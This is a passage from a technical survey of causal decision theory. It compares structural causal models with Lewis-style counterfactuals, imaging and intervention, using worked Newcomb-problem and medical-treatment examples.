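A small example shows how experiments can fail to settle a counterfactual. Let U be the result of a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1. A second, independent flip decides whether a patient receives a treatment. X records whether the patient is treated, and Y records whether the patient recovers. In one model, Y := U. In the other, Y := X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

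| U | Y untreated and treated, if Y := U | Y untreated and treated, if Y := X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

In both models, half the patients recover whether everyone is treated or no one is, and each combination of X and Y occurs equally often in the two models when nobody intervenes. But under Y := U the treatment makes no difference to anyone, while under Y := X xor U it changes the result for everyone, saving half the patients and killing the other half. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models and ask about a patient who took the treatment and died. The probability that this patient would have survived without it is 0 in the model where treatment has no effect and 1 in the other.

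A larger trial would not help us choose between the models, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But if we also assume that the treatment never kills anyone, the share of patients it saves equals the difference between the two recovery rates. That difference is zero, so the treatment saves no one, and only the model Y := U remains.

Data can also narrow the range of answers without determining a single one. In an example from Balke and Pearl, Ann's attendance at parties influences Bob's. He goes to 90% of the parties she attends and 10% of those she doesn't. One evening both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have been there if Ann had.

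If he does what Ann does unless he is angry with her, in which case he does the opposite, then his absence when she is also absent proves that he is not angry, so he would certainly have come if she had. If he sometimes misses parties because he is ill or busy, Balke and Pearl put the probability that he would have come at 90%.

To find the full range of possible answers, they sort the background factors into four types by how Bob would respond: he never goes, always goes, does what Ann does, or does the opposite. Let t be the probability that he always goes. To match the observed frequencies, the probabilities must then be t for never going, 0.9 − t for doing what Ann does and 0.1 − t for doing the opposite. When both are absent, Bob either never goes or does what Ann does, so the probability that he would have gone if Ann had is (0.9 − t) / 0.9. Since t lies between 0 and 0.1, this probability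 lies between 89% and 100%. It is 90% if what Bob would do with Ann there is independent of what he would do without her.

The same kind of reasoning nearly settles the counterfactual about the two-boxer who found $1,000. Suppose we observe many agents like those in the running Newcomb model, and also run an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee. In the experiment, half of those assigned to one-boxing find the million. Agents who choose one box and find the million make up 49.5% of the population, so at most 0.5% can be two-boxers who would have found it by taking one box. Two-boxers who leave with $1,000 make up 49.5%, so the probability that one of them would have found the million is at most 0.5 / 49.5, or about 1%, and in the running model it is 0.

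### The joint distribution as a choice

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that a modeller has to choose whatever experiments do not determine. In the main example, patients receive a random dose of a medicine between 0 and 10. Their health at each dose follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received a dose of 4, and her health was 5. The counterfactual question is what her health would have been at dose 6.

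The average patient would gain about 1.9 points. For Alice herself, De Lara offers several models that agree on every experiment:

- If each patient keeps the same rank at every dose, Alice is 2.8 points below average at both, and her health would have been 6.9.
- If the ranks reverse between the two doses, she would have been 2.8 points above average, at 12.6.
- If health at the two doses is correlated at about 0.6, her result would have been uncertain, with an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

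The obvious equation for an SCM sets health equal to the average for the dose plus a noise term. This assumes that patients keep the same health ranking at every dose, a choice that most people who write down an SCM do not notice they are making. Changing the average or the noise distribution would alter the experimental predictions but not that assumption.

To remedy this, De Lara replaces the single noise term with a random function that gives the patient's outcome at every dose. He calls this a *canonical representation* and proves that it can express the same causal content as any SCM without hidden common causes. Balke and Pearl's four types of Bob are a simple case, with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. The modeller first chooses how outcomes at different doses are related on a standard scale, then converts them to distributions that match the experiments. Anyone who disagrees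 about Alice can change the first step without changing the second.

De Lara cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted to restrict causal analysis to interventions. De Lara replies that we need counterfactuals to define harm, credit and fairness to an individual. In decision theory, they matter when utility depends on how what an agent got compares with what it would have got.

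De Lara calls the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong in some cases. We could not learn about Alice from experiments on doses and health alone, but we may know something about how the medicine works, just as a friend of Bob's may know whether he is angry. Adding such facts to the model can rule out some of the joint distributions, but it usually also adds background factors that nobody has measured, so part of the problem remains. In Newcomb's problem, most of the facts we need are given in the story, which specifies that the predictor filled the boxes before the agent acted.

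### The rules that structural counterfactuals obey

Some rules about potential outcomes hold in every SCM, whatever its equations. Galles and Pearl (1998) study three of them in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*. In the formulas below, two subscripts mean that we set two variables.

- Effectiveness: X_x(u) = x. If we set X to x, then X is x.
- Composition: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_x,w(u) = Y_x(u). If W would be w anyway once we set X to x, also forcing it to be w changes nothing else.
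- Reversibility: if Y_x,w(u) = y and W_x,y(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. Here Y and W must be different variables. If forcing W to be w would make Y equal y, and forcing Y to be y would make W equal w, then Y is y without either being forced.

In the context where the two-boxer found $1,000, setting the act to one-box leaves the forecast at two-boxing, so the payoff is $0. By composition, the payoff is still $0 if we also force the forecast to be two-boxing. With no initial intervention, composition reduces to consistency: if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u). The comparison of EDT and CDT relied on consistency. So did the argument about the two-boxer, where we assumed that agents who found the million by one-boxing would also find it if an experimenter made them one-box.

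Reversibility adds no constraint in acyclic models, but it does when variables influence each other in a loop. Suppose Ann and Bob both stayed at home, but each would have gone to the party if the other had. This seems coherent, and Lewis's theory allows it, but it violates reversibility. If we write it as a pair of equations in which each person does what the other does, there are two solutions, both at the party or both at home. Reversibility holds in models whose equations always have exactly one solution.

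Galles and Pearl show that effectiveness and composition are complete for acyclic models, meaning that every general truth about these counterfactuals follows from the two rules. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern points out that their proof assumes a known causal order of the variables, and gives complete sets of rules for wider classes of models.

Both rules also hold in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which, like Stalnaker's, is based on the closest possible worlds. Galles and Pearl concluded that acyclic SCMs place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's own. Halpern (2011) examines this claim in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* and finds that acyclic SCMs correspond to only some of the structures that Lewis's theory allows.

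Even so, the rules do not determine which counterfactuals a decision maker should use. Suppose we change the running Newcomb model so that P := A when E = 0 and the opposite of A when E = 1. The new model satisfies every rule, and in it the two-boxer who found $1,000 would have found $1,000,000 by taking one box. A one-boxer who favours backtracking counterfactuals can therefore accept the whole logic of SCMs and still disagree with a two-boxer about whether the model should have an arrow from the act to the forecast.

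### When no context determines the outcome

In every example so far, the context determines what would happen under each act. But if a coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. One could still add an exogenous variable that fixes the result. In quantum physics, however, this amounts to assuming that measurements nobody performs have definite results, and orthodox quantum theory does not include that assumption.

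Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements: a general treatment using hybrid causal models*, develop a method that avoids this assumption. It applies to questions about what an experimenter would have seen with a different measurement setting. Instead of a complete context, they keep fixed every recorded event that the setting does not influence, including events that the person asking does not know about. They call these events *fixtures*, and they call the resulting probability a *supposability*, since nobody could simply measure it as a frequency. With f for the fixtures, e for the evidence, a for the alternative setting and c for the result, the formula is:

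- Supposability of c = the sum over all f of Pr(c | a, f) × Pr(f | e)

Their simplest example has two experimenters, Tara and Vlad, who each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. If they measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Tara measures vertically and gets "up". Vlad measures along an axis halfway between vertical and horizontal, and Tara does not know his result. What is the probability that she would have got "right" if she had measured horizontally?

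Their earlier paper, *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2025), contains the calculation. Given that Tara got "up", Vlad got "down-left" with a probability of about 0.85 and "up-right" with about 0.15. Her choice of axis does not influence his result, so we keep his result fixed. Had she measured horizontally, she would have got "right" with a probability of 0.85 if his result was "down-left" and 0.15 if it was "up-right". The total probability that she would have got "right" is exactly 3/4 before rounding.

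If Tara ignored what happened, she would calculate 1/2. A rival method by Suresh and colleagues, which follows abduction, action and prediction more closely, also gives 1/2. It updates only the exogenous noise, and this experiment has none, so Tara's actual result doesn't affect the answer.

The 2026 paper uses a causal graph to identify the fixtures, instead of relying on distances in space and time as before. This works even when the experimenters communicate. For example, if Tara sends Vlad a signal that affects his later measurements, his results from then on are no longer fixtures.

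The formula closely resembles Skyrms's version of CDT, with the fixtures in place of his factors outside the agent's influence. But it gives up consistency, one of the rules for structural counterfactuals. Suppose we ask what Tara would have seen if she had measured vertically, as she did. Her own result depends on her setting, so it is not a fixture, and the formula gives a probability of 3/4 that she would have got "up". By consistency it should be 1, because she did get "up". Lewis's view of coins that are actually tossed would restore consistency here.

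## When the two frameworks give the same expected utility

In the running Newcomb model, Lewis's formula and the SCM both give $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. The two calculations agree whenever the context determines what each act would lead to, because they are then the same sum with its terms grouped differently.

### From contexts to dependency hypotheses

In an acyclic SCM, a context u determines a potential outcome for every act, and therefore a function that takes each act a to its utility U_a(u). Several contexts may determine the same function. We can group these contexts into a set K and write K(a) for the utility they share when A is set to a. K then specifies what Lewis wanted a dependency hypothesis to specify, which is how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Gallow builds dependency hypotheses in the same way when every act has a definite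 outcome. Each is a list of counterfactuals, one per act, that specify the act's outcome.

The proof takes four steps:

- By definition, E[U_a] = the sum over all contexts u of Pr(u) × U_a(u).
- Within a group, U_a(u) is always K(a), so we can add up the probabilities of its contexts: E[U_a] = the sum over all K of Pr(K) × K(a).
- In the contexts of K where the agent does a anyway, consistency gives U(u) = U_a(u) = K(a). The average utility given both a and K, which is Lewis's V(a & K), is therefore also K(a).
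- So E[U_a] = the sum over all K of Pr(K) × V(a & K), which is Lewis's formula.

The four contexts of the running Newcomb model fall into two groups:

| Group | Contexts (R, E) | Probability | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full | (one-box, 0) and (two-box, 1) | 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | (one-box, 1) and (two-box, 0) | 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.5 | $0 | $1,000 |

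The third step assumes that every act has nonzero probability within each group, as Lewis's formula always requires. A single context would not meet this requirement, because R determines the act, so the other act has probability zero. The SCM can still evaluate both acts in a single context by changing the equation for A.

Groups can also be too large. If we merge all four contexts into one group, K adds no information, so V(a & K) becomes E[U | A=a] and Lewis's formula gives the EDT figures of $990,000 and $11,000. Gallow proves that dividing a good group further leaves the expected utilities unchanged as long as each hypothesis, combined with an act, still fixes the chances and the agent has no evidence that bypasses those chances. In the $100 coin bet, an SCM with an exogenous variable for the coin splits Lewis's single hypothesis, on which heads would have a 50% chance, into "it would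 land heads" and "it would land tails". The bet has the same expected utility with or without this split.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows the equations. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, relaxes this assumption by treating dependency hypotheses as causal hypotheses, each of which combines a causal graph with a set of chances. Stalnaker's smoker had two such hypotheses, one in which a gene explains why smokers get more cancer and one in which smoking causes it. We can put both into a single SCM by adding an exogenous variable that represents which explanation is right, and his average risks are the same as before.

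Stern had two reasons for the change. First, James Joyce had complained that Lewis's hypotheses are too detailed for real people to entertain, whereas a graph with a few variables is manageable. Second, Ellery Eells had objected that counterfactual formulas may get Newcomb cases right for the wrong reason, because what matters is that the agent has no causal influence on the state. An SCM largely meets Eells's objection, since the modeller first leaves out the arrow from the act to the forecast, and the counterfactual follows from that.

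### Imaging and intervention

A second proof starts from possible worlds. Conditioning on an act excludes the worlds where the agent does something else and shares their probability among the remaining worlds, in proportion to the probability each already had. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded world separately, to the worlds most similar to it where the agent does the act.

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, shows that imaging gives the same probabilities as do(a) under two provisions:

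- Worlds with the same past are equally similar to any given world. An excluded world's closest neighbours are therefore all the worlds that share its past and contain the act.
- Equally similar worlds receive probability in proportion to their priors.

"Past" here means every variable that the act does not influence, and "future" means those that it may influence.

A case that Stern describes makes a good illustration. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from it, and the two effects cancel out in the overall statistics. Suppose that 1,000 people divide as follows:

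| Past | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 400 | 48 (12%) | 100 | 0 |
| No gene | 100 | 32 (32%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Of the 500 smokers, 80 get cancer, as do 80 of the 500 non-smokers, so the conditional probability of cancer is 16% for both groups. For imaging on smoking, a stands for smoking, z for a past and y for a future. The figures in brackets are for cancer among people without the gene.

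- Find the probability to be moved. The excluded worlds with past z have a total of Pr(z) − Pr(a, z). (400 non-smokers)
- Find the share that goes to future y. By the two provisions, it is Pr(a, y, z) / Pr(a, z), which equals Pr(y | a, z). (32 out of 100)
- Multiply the two. The world with a, y and z receives Pr(y | a, z) × Pr(z) − Pr(a, y, z). (0.32 × 400 = 128)
- Add what that world had to begin with, Pr(a, y, z). The result is Pr(y | a, z) × Pr(z). (128 + 32 = 160)

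This is the probability under do(a). An intervention leaves the probability of the past, Pr(z), unchanged, and the probability of the future then depends on the act and the past. For people with the gene, the same steps give 0.12 × 500 = 60. The risk is therefore 220 in 1,000, or 22%, under do(smoke) and 10% under do(not smoke). Here there is a health reason to avoid smoking under CDT, but not under EDT.

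In the Newcomb case, it is enough to describe a world by the act and the contents of the opaque box:

| World | Prior | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, box full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-boxing, box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxing, box full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning gives an expected payoff of $990,000 and imaging gives $500,000. The whole difference comes from the last world. Imaging moves that world's probability of 0.495 to the world where the agent takes one box and finds it empty.

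The agreement between the two frameworks depends mostly on the first provision. If the most similar worlds were instead those with the same predictor error E, imaging would match the backtracking reading of the counterfactuals, which favours one-boxing. Imaging is therefore causal only if the notion of similarity it uses is causal. Pearl justifies his choice of similarity by counting how many mechanisms one has to alter. A world whose history differs from ours in several places needs more alterations than one that differs only from the act onwards.

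Pearl's formula also has a gap, because it is undefined when Pr(a | z) is zero. If the past includes the disposition R, an agent disposed to two-box never one-boxes, so the formula can't divide probability among the one-boxing worlds in proportion to their priors. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* avoids this problem by including the whole context in the description of a world. Each context then has one world that solves the original equations and one that solves the altered equations, and imaging moves all the probability from the first to the second. In the context where R is two-box and E is 0, a probability of 0.495 moves from a world where the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 to one where it takes one box and gets nothing. No ties arise, so the second provision is unnecessary.

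The destination world breaks the equation A := R and has zero probability in the original model. Huber therefore starts from a broader distribution that gives every combination of values some probability, including combinations that break the equations. Conditioning that distribution on the altered equations gives the same result as imaging. Joyce (2010), in *Causal Reasoning and Backtracking*, also finds that causal graphs, imaging and causal partitions give the same result for how strongly a cause supports its effect, provided one describes the situation correctly.

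Pearl's construction redistributes the probability of a non-smoker with cancer and a non-smoker without it in the same way if they have the same past, regardless of what actually happened to them afterwards. Huber's construction keeps the context, so it can also be used to work out what would have happened to a particular person.

### What the agent needs to know

Ordinary CDT needs only the distribution of outcomes under do(a) for each act separately, because E[U_a] is an average over the outcomes of a single act. It does not need the joint distribution of outcomes across acts.

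No experiment could tell apart the two treatment models from the previous section, even though they have no dependency hypotheses in common. In one model, the patient either recovers regardless of treatment or dies regardless. The other model's hypotheses are that the patient recovers only if treated and that the patient recovers only if untreated. If recovery is worth 100 and treatment lowers utility by 1, both models give an expected utility of 49 for treating and 50 for not treating. Lewis's formula uses the probabilities of the dependency hypotheses, which experiments often cannot determine, but whatever the experiments leave undetermined cancels out of the sum.

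Learning more about the past does not change this. Suppose that the evidence e concerns only variables that the act does not influence. An intervention on the act leaves those variables as they were in every context, so the same contexts fit the evidence before and after it. This gives a simple rule:

- Pr(Y_a = y | e) = Pr(y | do(a), e), if the act cannot affect anything that e is about.

In the smoking example, a person who tests positive for the gene faces a risk of 12% from smoking and 0% from not smoking. Conditioning on the test before or after intervening gives the same figures. Both are also ordinary conditional probabilities, so EDT and CDT now agree. In general, the two theories agree once the agent knows the whole past, provided that both acts still have nonzero probability given that past.

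Interventional probabilities are enough to calculate expected utility if both the utility of an outcome does not depend on what another act would have led to and the agent's evidence concerns only things the act cannot affect. If the evidence concerns something the act can affect, the calculation may require cross-world quantities.

### Acts with an "or" in them

So far, every act has set a variable to a single value. Halpern gives a counterfactual that does not: if a candidate had chosen a different running mate or had spent his campaign money more wisely, he would have won. An intervention has to replace an equation with a constant, and the "or" leaves both the equation and the constant unspecified. Similarity theories can handle the sentence because they define its truth by the closest worlds where he did at least one of these things.

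Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, considers this gap acceptable for some modelling purposes but not for a theory of what conditionals mean in natural language. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that many similarity orderings may correspond to the same acyclic SCM. These orderings give the same results for every intervention but may rank worlds differently for other suppositions, so turning the SCM into an ordering may not fill the gap.

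Imaging provides a way to choose. Pearl applies his two provisions to "b or c" and finds that the result is equivalent to a policy, a rule for what the agent does given each observation. Under this policy, the agent observes the past z and then picks b or c at random, in the ratio Pr(b | z) to Pr(c | z). Pearl doubts that people who say "b or c" always have this policy in mind.

His example is a group of diners whose taxi driver took them to restaurant 1, which was terrible. They think they should have asked for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. If we know nothing else and assume that ruling out restaurant 1 would leave the ratio between the other two unchanged, the diners would have gone to each of those two with probability 0.5.

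Now suppose there are two types of driver. One driver in ten takes everybody to restaurant 3. The other nine take 8/9 of their customers to restaurant 1 and 1/9 to restaurant 2. The overall percentages are the same as before, since 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. But with restaurant 1 ruled out, drivers of the second type would always go to restaurant 2, so the probabilities are now 0.9 for restaurant 2 and 0.1 for restaurant 3.

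The two methods can even rank the restaurants in opposite orders. If a fifth of the drivers always went to restaurant 3, the overall ratio would put restaurant 3 ahead by about 69% to 31%, while imaging within each type would put restaurant 2 ahead by 80% to 20%.

The difference affects expected utility. Suppose the food is good with probability 0.9 at restaurant 2 and 0.3 at restaurant 3. The chance of a good meal is then 0.6 on the first calculation and 0.84 on the second. For "take us to restaurant 2", both calculations give a chance of 0.9 whatever the drivers are like, as long as the food does not depend on who drove.

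Pearl presents the dispute as a dialogue in which the defender of imaging replies that someone who believes the story about the two types should accept 0.9, and that someone without such information can do no better than 0.5. The structural modeller answers that the known facts support only a range, from 0.3 to 0.9 in the food example, and that keeping the overall ratio is an arbitrary assumption. Joyce told Pearl that defenders of imaging might not accept his formula for "or", because it presupposes that each world has a definite set of closest worlds for the disjunction.

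The structural modeller has the better case about decisions. The diners can only give the driver an instruction, and where the driver goes is a consequence of that act. If the model includes an equation for the driver's response, do(instruction) is an ordinary intervention and both methods give the same answer. If nobody knows how drivers respond, a similarity ordering will not supply that information.

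In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) extend SCMs directly to counterfactuals with "or" in the antecedent. They average over the interventions that would make the antecedent true, giving more weight to altered models that are closer to the original. This brings a measure of closeness back into the structural account.

### Has the structural approach settled the question?

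In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl writes that research on causal inference "has settled this debate" about which probabilities belong in an expected utility. He gives three reasons for preferring SCMs to Lewis's closest worlds. First, people largely agree about causal claims even though they judge similarity differently. Second, people can store a few equations but could not store and search all the possible worlds. Third, SCMs have led to practical methods for estimating effects from data.

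The second reason is strong. A model with five yes-or-no variables has 32 combinations of values. A similarity theory must rank them by similarity to each world, while an SCM may need only a few short equations. The first reason is weaker, because modellers also disagree about equations. One-boxers and two-boxers, for example, may disagree about whether to draw an arrow from the act to the forecast. The larger difficulty is that defining E[U_a] precisely does not show that a rational agent should maximise it, so a defender of EDT can accept every calculation in this section and still prefer E[U | A=a].

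Pearl's claim also depends on which conditionals it covers. Halpern constructs a model with feedback that no similarity ordering can match, though its equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. The model behaves like three switches that are all off. Turning on the first would turn on the second and leave the third off, turning on the second would turn on the third and leave the first off, and turning on the third would turn on the first and leave the second off.

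Now take the closest world in which at least one switch is on, and suppose the first is on there. This must be one of the closest worlds where the first switch is on, so the second is on and the third is off. But it is also one of the closest worlds where the second is on, so the third must be on, which is a contradiction. Starting from either of the other switches leads to a contradiction too.

The argument relies on the supposition "at least one switch is on", which contains an "or". Galles and Pearl set aside Lewis's axiom about such suppositions because their language could not express them, but Halpern shows that the axiom also restricts sentences without an "or". He knows of no interesting real situation that needs such a model, and suspects that these models represent causality poorly. Acyclic SCMs, including the running Newcomb model, are not affected.

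A conflict does arise in acyclic models when one conditional contains another. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends the SCM account to these sentences by carrying out the interventions one after the other. Stern works through an example with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two executioners fire, and the prisoner dies. Either shot would have been enough, and each executioner fires only on the signal. Consider this inference:

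- If the first executioner had fired, then the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled.
- The first executioner did fire.
- Therefore, the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled.

The first line is true on Briggs's account. Setting the executioner to fire removes the equation that links the shot to the signal, so the shot still occurs when we then set the captain to stay silent. The second line is also true, but the conclusion is false, because if we only set the captain to stay silent, neither executioner fires. The inference is an instance of *modus ponens* ("if p then q; p; therefore q"), which is valid in both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories. Lewis and Stalnaker would reject the first line. The executioner did fire, so the closest world where this happens is the actual one, and there the prisoner would have lived without a signal.

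Stern keeps closest worlds but changes how they are used to evaluate nested conditionals. Each "if" adds a supposition to a list, a later supposition removes any earlier one that it contradicts, and we then look for the closest worlds that fit the list. This reproduces Briggs's verdicts without implying that the actual world is less similar to itself than some other world is. But modus ponens then fails for nested conditionals, and "if p, then if q, r" no longer always means the same as "if p and q, r".

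Briggs's account gives up another familiar rule, that one may replace a supposition with a logically equivalent one. "If the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have lived" is true. Not signalling is logically equivalent to "not signalling while the first executioner fires, or not signalling while he does not". But on Briggs's account, a conditional whose supposition contains "or" must hold under every intervention that makes the supposition true. In one of those interventions, the first executioner fires without a signal and the prisoner dies, so the rewritten conditional is false.

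Neither result changes an expected utility. CDT evaluates an act by the payoff it would lead to, and a payoff is not itself a conditional. Briggs notes that modus ponens remains valid when the consequent is not a conditional. Lewis's formula needs modus ponens only in those cases, to infer an outcome from a dependency hypothesis and an act. An agent planning two acts in advance can also set both variables at once, since the order of interventions matters only when they are on the same variable.

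The logic of nested conditionals is still developing. In *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Barbero (2026) studies models whose laws do not fix a unique effect, and finds that allowing nested counterfactuals is one way to express that a law is deterministic.

Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, replies to Briggs's attack on modus ponens, but also presents a class of counterexamples to theories that evaluate every causal counterfactual by intervening. These counterexamples may be more serious for CDT than a problem with nested sentences, because CDT relies on causal counterfactuals. They would change CDT's advice only if they included simple suppositions about what an agent might do.

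## Treating a choice as an intervention

Meek and Glymour argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that EDT and CDT can both maximise ordinary conditional expected utility and still give different advice, if they apply the formula to different events. On their reading, the two sides disagree about what happens causally when somebody decides. Two-boxers think a decision is an intervention, an event from outside the modelled system that settles the act, and one-boxers think it is not.

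### Adding a node for the decision

To try this in the running Newcomb model, we add an exogenous variable I for the agent's decision. It has three values: one-box, two-box and idle, which means that the agent does not intervene. The equation for the act becomes:

- A := R if I is idle, and A := I otherwise

Nothing in the model influences I, and I directly influences only A. Suppose that I is idle with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other values with probability 0.05, independently of R and E.

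| Condition on | Chance of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A = one-box | 0.941 | $941,000 |
| A = two-box | 0.059 | $60,000 |
| I = one-box | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| I = two-box | 0.5 | $501,000 |
| I = idle | 0.5 | $500,500 |

Every figure is an ordinary conditional expectation. Conditioning on the act favours one-boxing, while conditioning on the decision favours two-boxing by $1,000, as CDT does. The last row shows an option that decision problems usually leave out. Stern welcomes its inclusion because people can choose whether to interfere with their habits as well as what to do.

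### Why the decision carries no news

Meek and Glymour's result rests on the *causal Markov condition*, under which each variable in a causal graph is probabilistically independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. The condition assumes that the graph includes every common cause of its variables. It holds in any acyclic SCM whose exogenous variables are independent of one another. Since I has no causes in the model, it must be independent of all its non-effects, including the forecast.

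We can check this by tracing the two paths between I and P, which are I → A ← R → P and I → A → U ← P. Each contains a *collider*, a variable where two arrows on the path meet. A path with a collider transmits no information unless we condition on the collider or on one of its effects.

An agent that knows its decision also knows its act, which is a collider (a common effect of its decision and its disposition). Knowing the act gives the agent no further evidence about its disposition, because the decision fully accounts for the act. An observer who learns only that the agent took one box should be 95% confident that it was disposed to do so. If the observer then learns that the decision variable, I, was set to one-box, that confidence should return to 50%.

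The condition does not guarantee this for an agent that has evidence about its decision's effects. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock extends the approach to cases involving crystal balls.

Pearl's do-operator gives the same $500,000 and $501,000 without the extra node. It replaces the equation for A, so we don't need probabilities for what the agent will decide. The two methods are closely related. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that one can treat the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

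The difference matters for Meek and Glymour's claim that both sides can use the same rule. The conditional probability Pr(S | I) is undefined if Pr(I) is zero. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern points out that Meek and Glymour treat the node as actually idle and its other values as hypothetical. One might therefore give those values probability zero, but conditioning on them would then mean asking what would be likely after a hypothetical act, which is closer to imaging than to EDT.

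If the agent gives intervening a positive probability, the predictor's record limits that probability. In the model above, a tenth of the agents intervene and the predictor is right about only half of them, so its overall accuracy falls from 99% to 94.1%. For its accuracy to stay at 99%, at most 2% of the agents could intervene, even if the predictor never misread a disposition.

### Which acts are interventions

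It takes some causal knowledge to tell whether an action is an intervention on a particular variable. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling him that it is stolen. If he doesn't care how he becomes wealthy, this is an intervention on whether he considers himself wealthy. A more typical person would be less happy knowing the money is stolen, so the gift would affect his happiness directly as well as through his wealth.

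Their definition uses states of the world, each of which determines the result of every act, as a context does. A decision is a *direct intervention* on X if it meets two requirements:

- In at least one state of the world, different decisions give X different values.
- In every state of the world, any two decisions that give X the same value also give every other variable the same value.

The decision must therefore affect other things only through X. For example, a doctor who offers a patient a small payment to take a treatment is intervening on whether the patient takes it. A large payment may not qualify, because the patient could spend it on better health care. Giving a drug without the patient's knowledge qualifies if the drug has no placebo effect, but not if its only effect is a placebo effect.

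The node I passes both tests because it can change the act, and any two of its values that lead to the same act also lead to the same forecast and payoff. Both tests concern a decision's effects, so neither checks whether something in the model causes the decision. Heckerman and Shachter assume that nothing does, because the decision is under the decision maker's control.

Schwarz objects to this assumption in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), arguing that a genuine choice in the everyday sense need not be an intervention in the technical sense. Schwarz considers two possible sources of the predictor's errors. The agent's disposition may not fully determine its act, which leaves room for a separate cause such as I. Or the disposition may determine the act, but the predictor has imperfect access to that disposition.

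The running Newcomb model is of the latter kind. All the error comes from E, and in the original equation, A := R, only R determines A. Meek and Glymour's method therefore has no event to condition on, although the agent still has to decide what to do. Schwarz adds that robots also face decisions, and almost nobody believes their choices are free of prior causes. The do-operator still works in this model because it changes the equation, but one then has to explain what that change represents for an agent whose past determines its act.

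Stern agrees that agents sometimes cannot intervene and compares several cases:

- Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it has no influence on her plan to dress up. Her decision is an intervention, and colouring her skin is no reason to expect fatigue.
- A predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The subject does not control the air pressure, so she should be certain that she is not intervening.
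- A predictor is right in every possible case. If the subject could set her act independently of her earlier behaviour, the act and the forecast could come apart, so she cannot intervene.

In the cases with predictors, Stern thinks that EDT gives the right advice and that the agent should take one box. On this view, which decision theory to use depends on the causal details, and a predictor's fallibility is not enough to show that the agent can intervene.

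The agent may not know whether it is intervening. Stern considers averaging the two theories' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's confidence that it is intervening. If the agent is 10% confident, one-boxing is worth 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $990,000 = $941,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $501,000 + 0.9 × $11,000 = $60,000. We got the same figures by conditioning on the act in the model with I. The average favours two-boxing only if the agent is more than about 99.9% sure that it is intervening. Stern rejects the rule because it ignores the different ways an agent can fail to intervene.

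Stern's later paper sets out a better reply for interventionists who want to defend two-boxing. On this view, only interventions are genuine choices, and standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. A subject facing a reliable predictor should be confident that she is not making a genuine choice. But if she isn't, those standards don't apply to her, so she should set that possibility aside and choose as if she were intervening.

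The reply is consistent, but it weakens Meek and Glymour's claim to have found a factual dispute beneath the normative one. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on every causal fact, including that the agent has at most a 2% chance of intervening, and still disagree about whether the decision should take into account the possibility that the agent does not intervene. That is a disagreement about how to choose, much like the one between EDT and CDT.

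### Muscle spasms

Something other than the agent's disposition can determine the act without being a choice. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes cause one-boxing. Because they are independent of the agent's disposition, they count as interventions in the technical sense, but the agent cannot control them and they need not respond to its beliefs or desires.

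We add such spasms to the running Newcomb model by replacing I with a variable F. A spasm makes the agent take one box with probability 0.01 and both boxes with probability 0.01. Otherwise, A := R.

| Condition on | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A = one-box | $980,200 |
| A = two-box | $20,800 |
| A spasm that takes one box | $500,000 |
| A spasm that takes both boxes | $501,000 |

Conditioning on the spasms gives exactly the CDT figures. This is a sensible way to estimate what each act would lead to, because the spasms determine the act at random, as in a randomized experiment. But it is wrong as an account of what the agent is choosing, because the agent is not deciding which spasm to have.

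The mistake could also lead to bad advice. Suppose that when a spasm makes the agent take both boxes, it also strains the agent's arm, which costs $2,000. Conditioning on the spasms now gives $499,000 for two-boxing, which is less than the $500,000 for one-boxing. But an agent that took both boxes deliberately would not strain its arm.

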